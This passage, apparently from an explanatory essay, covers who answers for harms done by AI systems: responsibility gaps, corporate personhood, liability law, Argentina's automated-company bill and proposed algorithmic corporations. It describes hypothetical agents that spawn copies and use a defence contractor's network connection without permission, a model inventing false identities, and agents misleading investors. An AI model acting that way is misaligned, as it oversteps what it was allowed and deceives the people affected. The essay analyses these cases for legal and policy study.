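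Combining these systems doesn't always strengthen whoever is in charge. Chinese leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and officials have responded by manipulating the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders asked a language model to assess the provinces instead, officials would try to influence the documents it relied on. The leaders might then trust a distorted report more because a machine had written it.

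Mistakes can also spread further when an institution acts on a system's outputs. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, a fraud-detection program at the British welfare department wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. These errors mattered because the department, unlike the program, could investigate people and had authority over their income. Frontline staff also relied on the program's outputs, so they were in a poor position to correct them.

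An AI system can become harder to switch off, even if it never resists, once the people who could do its work are gone. A regulator might order a bank to stop using a faulty lending model, and the bank could comply within an hour. But if the bank had dismissed its loan officers years earlier, it would also have to stop lending, and businesses that needed credit that week would ask the regulator to let it turn the model back on.

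## Who is responsible when power has no mind behind it?

Suppose the bank's faulty lending model had already turned down a hundred sound businesses, and ten of them had closed. The owners would want compensation, and they would probably also want somebody to admit fault. But the engineers followed accepted practice, the directors bought a model that had passed its tests, and the model can't apologise or be punished.

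A *responsibility gap* occurs when no person or body can fairly be held fully responsible for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers and users may be unable to predict or control the machines' behavior. In the bank's case, the gap concerns blame more than money. A court could order the bank to pay the ten owners even if nobody who worked there deserved blame. The owners would go uncompensated only if the bank had no money or the law didn't make it liable.

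### Companies as legal persons

Courts have long held companies liable without assuming that they feel anything. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit because it is a legal person, meaning something that can have rights and duties of its own. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The river has no intentions, but the law appoints people to act for it.

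Lawyers disagree about why a company counts as a person. According to the fiction theory, the law treats it as one for convenience, though it isn't. The concession theory adds that the state grants this status and can attach conditions to it. Under either theory, a legislature could make an AI system a legal person without deciding whether it has a mind, but neither theory gives a reason to do so. Treating companies as persons is useful because they usually have assets that can compensate a victim and people who can follow a court order, while a program that owns nothing has neither.

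On the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for people who have agreed to act together. The theory doesn't fit AI, because a program has makers and users but no members.

The realist theory is more favourable to AI. It holds that companies have their own interests and make their own decisions, which the law recognises rather than invents. An AI system could similarly have goals that its makers didn't choose. But a court would have to know which AI system to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to speed up a family's internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and use several low-cost programs. Three months later, FBI agents report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The programs no longer exist, and nobody can identify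 the AI that authorised the change. A court can identify a company by its registered name, but in this example it isn't even clear how many AI agents there are.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended. Courts apply these offences to companies by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to the company. In 1909, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose employees had given a customer illegal discounts.

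It is harder to hold a company responsible when no single employee is guilty enough. In 1987 a British ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But under English law a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if a senior person who was its "directing mind" was guilty, and the case collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution couldn't prove this of anyone. In 2007 Parliament created an offence that depends on how an organisation manages its activities.

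American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. An appeals court did so in 1987, when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. If one clerk knows the reporting rule and another knows how much a customer withdrew, the bank counts as knowing both.

With AI, there may be no employee whose knowledge a court can attribute to the company. A salesman who invents a customer review knows that it's false, so a court can treat his company as knowing it too. If a program invents the review, the court has to decide whether the program "knows" anything, or look for a person who knew the review was false.

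A Singapore court considered a simple version of this problem in 2020. A fault on the trading platform Quoine had caused a program belonging to the company B2C2 to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The court looked mainly at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and ruled for B2C2. This approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules. But no engineer wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to invent false identities, so a court that examined its engineers' intentions would probably find nothing dishonest.

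The law can also impose liability without intent. An employer generally has to pay when an employee wrongfully injures someone at work, even if it chose and supervised that employee carefully. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. New European Union rules expressly include software and cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

Neither approach fits AI perfectly. An employer's liability usually requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it's unclear what would count as negligence by a program. Product liability requires a defect, and it's also unclear whether a model is defective if it gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. The harm might also come from a change another company made to the model, or from the task a user gave it. A legislature could avoid these questions by making whoever runs an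 AI system pay for all the harm it does. Most victims would then get compensation, but a careful operator would be as liable as a reckless one, and the payment wouldn't show that anyone was to blame.

### Anger at companies and algorithms

People can blame a company without thinking it has feelings. In *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (2015), the psychologist Tage Rai and the political scientist Daniel Diermeier found that people got angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims. They argue that anger requires the wrongdoer to seem capable of planning, while sympathy requires the victim to seem capable of suffering. This fits Knobe and Prinz's finding that people ascribe intentions to companies more readily than feelings.

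Algorithms seem to attract less blame than people do. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues compared how people react when a person or an algorithm discriminates by sex in hiring. Across eight studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated. The result held in online samples, a roughly representative sample and a group of technology workers. Participants were less inclined to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive, and Bigman and colleagues think this explains the difference.

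The participants also held the company less responsible. So a company might attract less criticism if it replaced a prejudiced manager with a biased program, though the rejected applicants would lose the same jobs. It's reasonable to be less angry with something that has no prejudice, but less reasonable to excuse the directors, who chose the program and could have tested it. However, the participants were reacting to descriptions, and a woman who had actually lost a job might be just as angry whether a manager or a program had rejected her.

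### Personhood as a shield

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a complaint from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline denied liability for what its chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that claim and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

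The airline's position would have been stronger if the chatbot really had been a legal person. Many people who sue AI companies argue that the company sold a faulty product with too few safeguards. In an August 2026 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury warned that if the product were a person, its maker could compare it to an employee who had ignored instructions. In 2018 she coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" for the way companies evade responsibility by describing their technology in human terms. She thinks warnings about "rogue" AI and philosophical arguments for AI rights both help companies do this.

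Chowdhury also denies that AI acts intentionally, but her legal argument doesn't depend on that claim. A dog has its own aims, and in many places its owner still has to pay if it bites someone. Similarly, even if an AI system is an agent, the law could still hold its maker liable.

Chesterman has a similar worry about the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should at present.

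Poibeau argues in *The Wrong Question?* that people contradict themselves by describing AI systems as autonomous agents but governing them as artifacts they can always control. He thinks this contradiction deserves more direct attention than the question of consciousness alone. Both descriptions can be true, as they are of a trained dog on a lead. But a company may use whichever description suits it, calling its system a product when selling it and an autonomous agent when the system does damage. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly prevents this by barring anyone who made, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

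Companies can still blame one another, which the AI researcher Kate Crawford calls "accountability laundering" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *‘Going rogue’*). The designer, the company that deploys the system, its business customer and the final user can each suggest that one of the others is responsible, without having to claim that the AI is a person.

### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026 the Argentine president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that he described businesses with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would make their own decisions in situations that are hard to predict. Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, argued for the plan in a *Financial Times* article. They compared it to the 1602 founding of the Dutch East India Company, which they credited with giving the world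 the limited liability company.

The bill is less radical than this suggests, since the legal person would still be the company and not the AI. It would replace a companies law in force since 1972. Article 14 of the government's May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "automated company" as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its normal operation. Such a company would have to state in its statutes that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name.

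CNA also reported that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that these companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional. Article 1 of Argentina's draft bill requires at least one member, but other articles allow that member to be another company. The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens. These organisations would need a human representative for some legal acts, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations when it is set up. According to Fossaceca, in *Algocracia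 y DAO*, an administrator would answer for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, or a breach of the law, the statutes or their instructions.

Article 14 makes the automated company liable for damage by AI, up to the value of its own assets. It mentions neither intent nor negligence. If a company has assets of 100,000 and its AI agents cause damage of 1 million, the victims would be short by 900,000, because the company's owners normally risk only the money they agreed to put in.

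The victims could sue the administrator for poor supervision. They could also rely on Article 3, which lets a court disregard the company's separate personality and make its owners or controllers pay. A court could do this if, for example, somebody had used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victims wouldn't have to prove fraudulent intent. But the article restricts this remedy to exceptional cases. If the owners behaved properly and the administrator was careful, the victims would probably bear the loss.

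Ordinary limited companies can leave the same shortfall, but an automated company might be able to do business on a very large scale with little capital. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the bill drew on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, head of a satellite company. Kargieman had proposed insurance, supervisory bodies, a human committee that shared the company's liability, and an off switch, but the bill left all of these out. Compulsory insurance would have been the most direct way to cover the missing 900,000.

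The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personality is a "master key" that would let AI into financial, economic and political systems. He also used Milei's own comparison, the Dutch East India Company, to argue against him. The company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the city of Batavia there and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to deal with.

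Milei is right that registration would help a victim find somebody to sue, but that doesn't answer Harari's worry about how much power such companies might gain. Harari's example doesn't quite support his emphasis on the danger of removing accountable people, though, because the Dutch East India Company burned the port even though it had human directors and shareholders. The bill's human administrator might not be much of a safeguard either, because someone who is supposed to supervise ten thousand decisions a day can't examine many of them.

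At the Senate's committee debate on the bill in June, Sturzenegger said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The debate stalled, then resumed in August, and the bill was still in committee in late September. On 30 November the government called extraordinary sessions of Congress for December. The decree limits these sessions to eleven topics, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026). The companies bill is not among the topics listed in Río Negro's *«Súper RIGI» y PASO* (2026), so Congress is unlikely to vote on it before 2027.

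### Tracing, legal duties and assets at stake

Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law than create new legal persons. He wants developers to make code traceable, people to have strict duties of oversight, and companies to set money aside for possible harms. He notes that the law already treats an algorithm's errors much like slips of a pen, which are the writer's responsibility.

Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to connect each AI system's actions to a person, but they don't think this is enough. If an agent makes thousands of decisions that its owner never sees, threatening her with liability may not change them. Liability still gives her a reason not to run an agent she can't control, provided that a court can find her and she can pay. It does little about a downloaded model that an unknown person is running abroad.

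Another approach is to give AI systems their own legal duties. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who uses AI agents to collect data from websites, search patents and prepare forecasts for investors. The agents might break a website's terms, copy a patented invention or mislead the investors. They can do these things whether or not the law recognises them as persons, so Kolt calls them "de facto" subjects of law. Kolt supports designing AI systems to follow the law.

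If this worked, it would prevent harm before anybody had to sue. But some laws are hard to build into a program. Whether an over-optimistic forecast is fraudulent depends partly on whether its author believed it, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI agent to believe something. Kolt adds that existing laws weren't written with such agents in mind, and that AI may come to influence the rules that govern it. Even if an agent has a legal duty, when it breaks the law and has no property, its victims still need a person or company to compensate them.

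Arbel and colleagues propose to solve that problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Only actions carrying the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's, and the certificate would let a court trace them to the A-corp and its owner. The owner could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

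The A-corp is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. They need money and computing power for almost any goal, and would lose some of both if a court ordered the A-corp to pay damages. This would give them a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it, and to keep out other AI systems that might waste the A-corp's resources. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of money and disappear, like Alchian's travellers on the roads without petrol stations. None of this requires the systems to be conscious. A system that needs money for its plans has a reason to avoid a fine even if it can't fear one, so the threat of prosecution could matter to an algorithm, contrary to what critics of the Argentine bill say.

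The incentive depends on how much the A-corp can lose. Suppose a shortcut would earn it 20,000 but has a 5% chance of causing 1 million in damage, for which it would certainly be liable. The expected damages are 50,000, so an A-corp that could pay the full 1 million should refuse. But if it owns only 100,000, its expected loss is 5,000, and the shortcut looks profitable. Several A-corps with the same goal could exploit this by leaving the riskiest work to one with few assets, as human business groups sometimes do with subsidiaries.

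Lawmakers could require an A-corp to hold more assets or insurance. More assets would make it more responsive to fines but also more powerful. Arbel and colleagues build on the idea of instrumental convergence, so they are proposing to give AI systems legal control of the resources those systems would be expected to seek. The human owners might keep only formal control.

None of this is necessary for the bank's faulty lending model, because the bank is easy to find, chose the model, and can probably pay the ten owners. An A-corp would be more useful when agents run whole businesses and nobody understands what the agents are doing, but a government could also ban such businesses.
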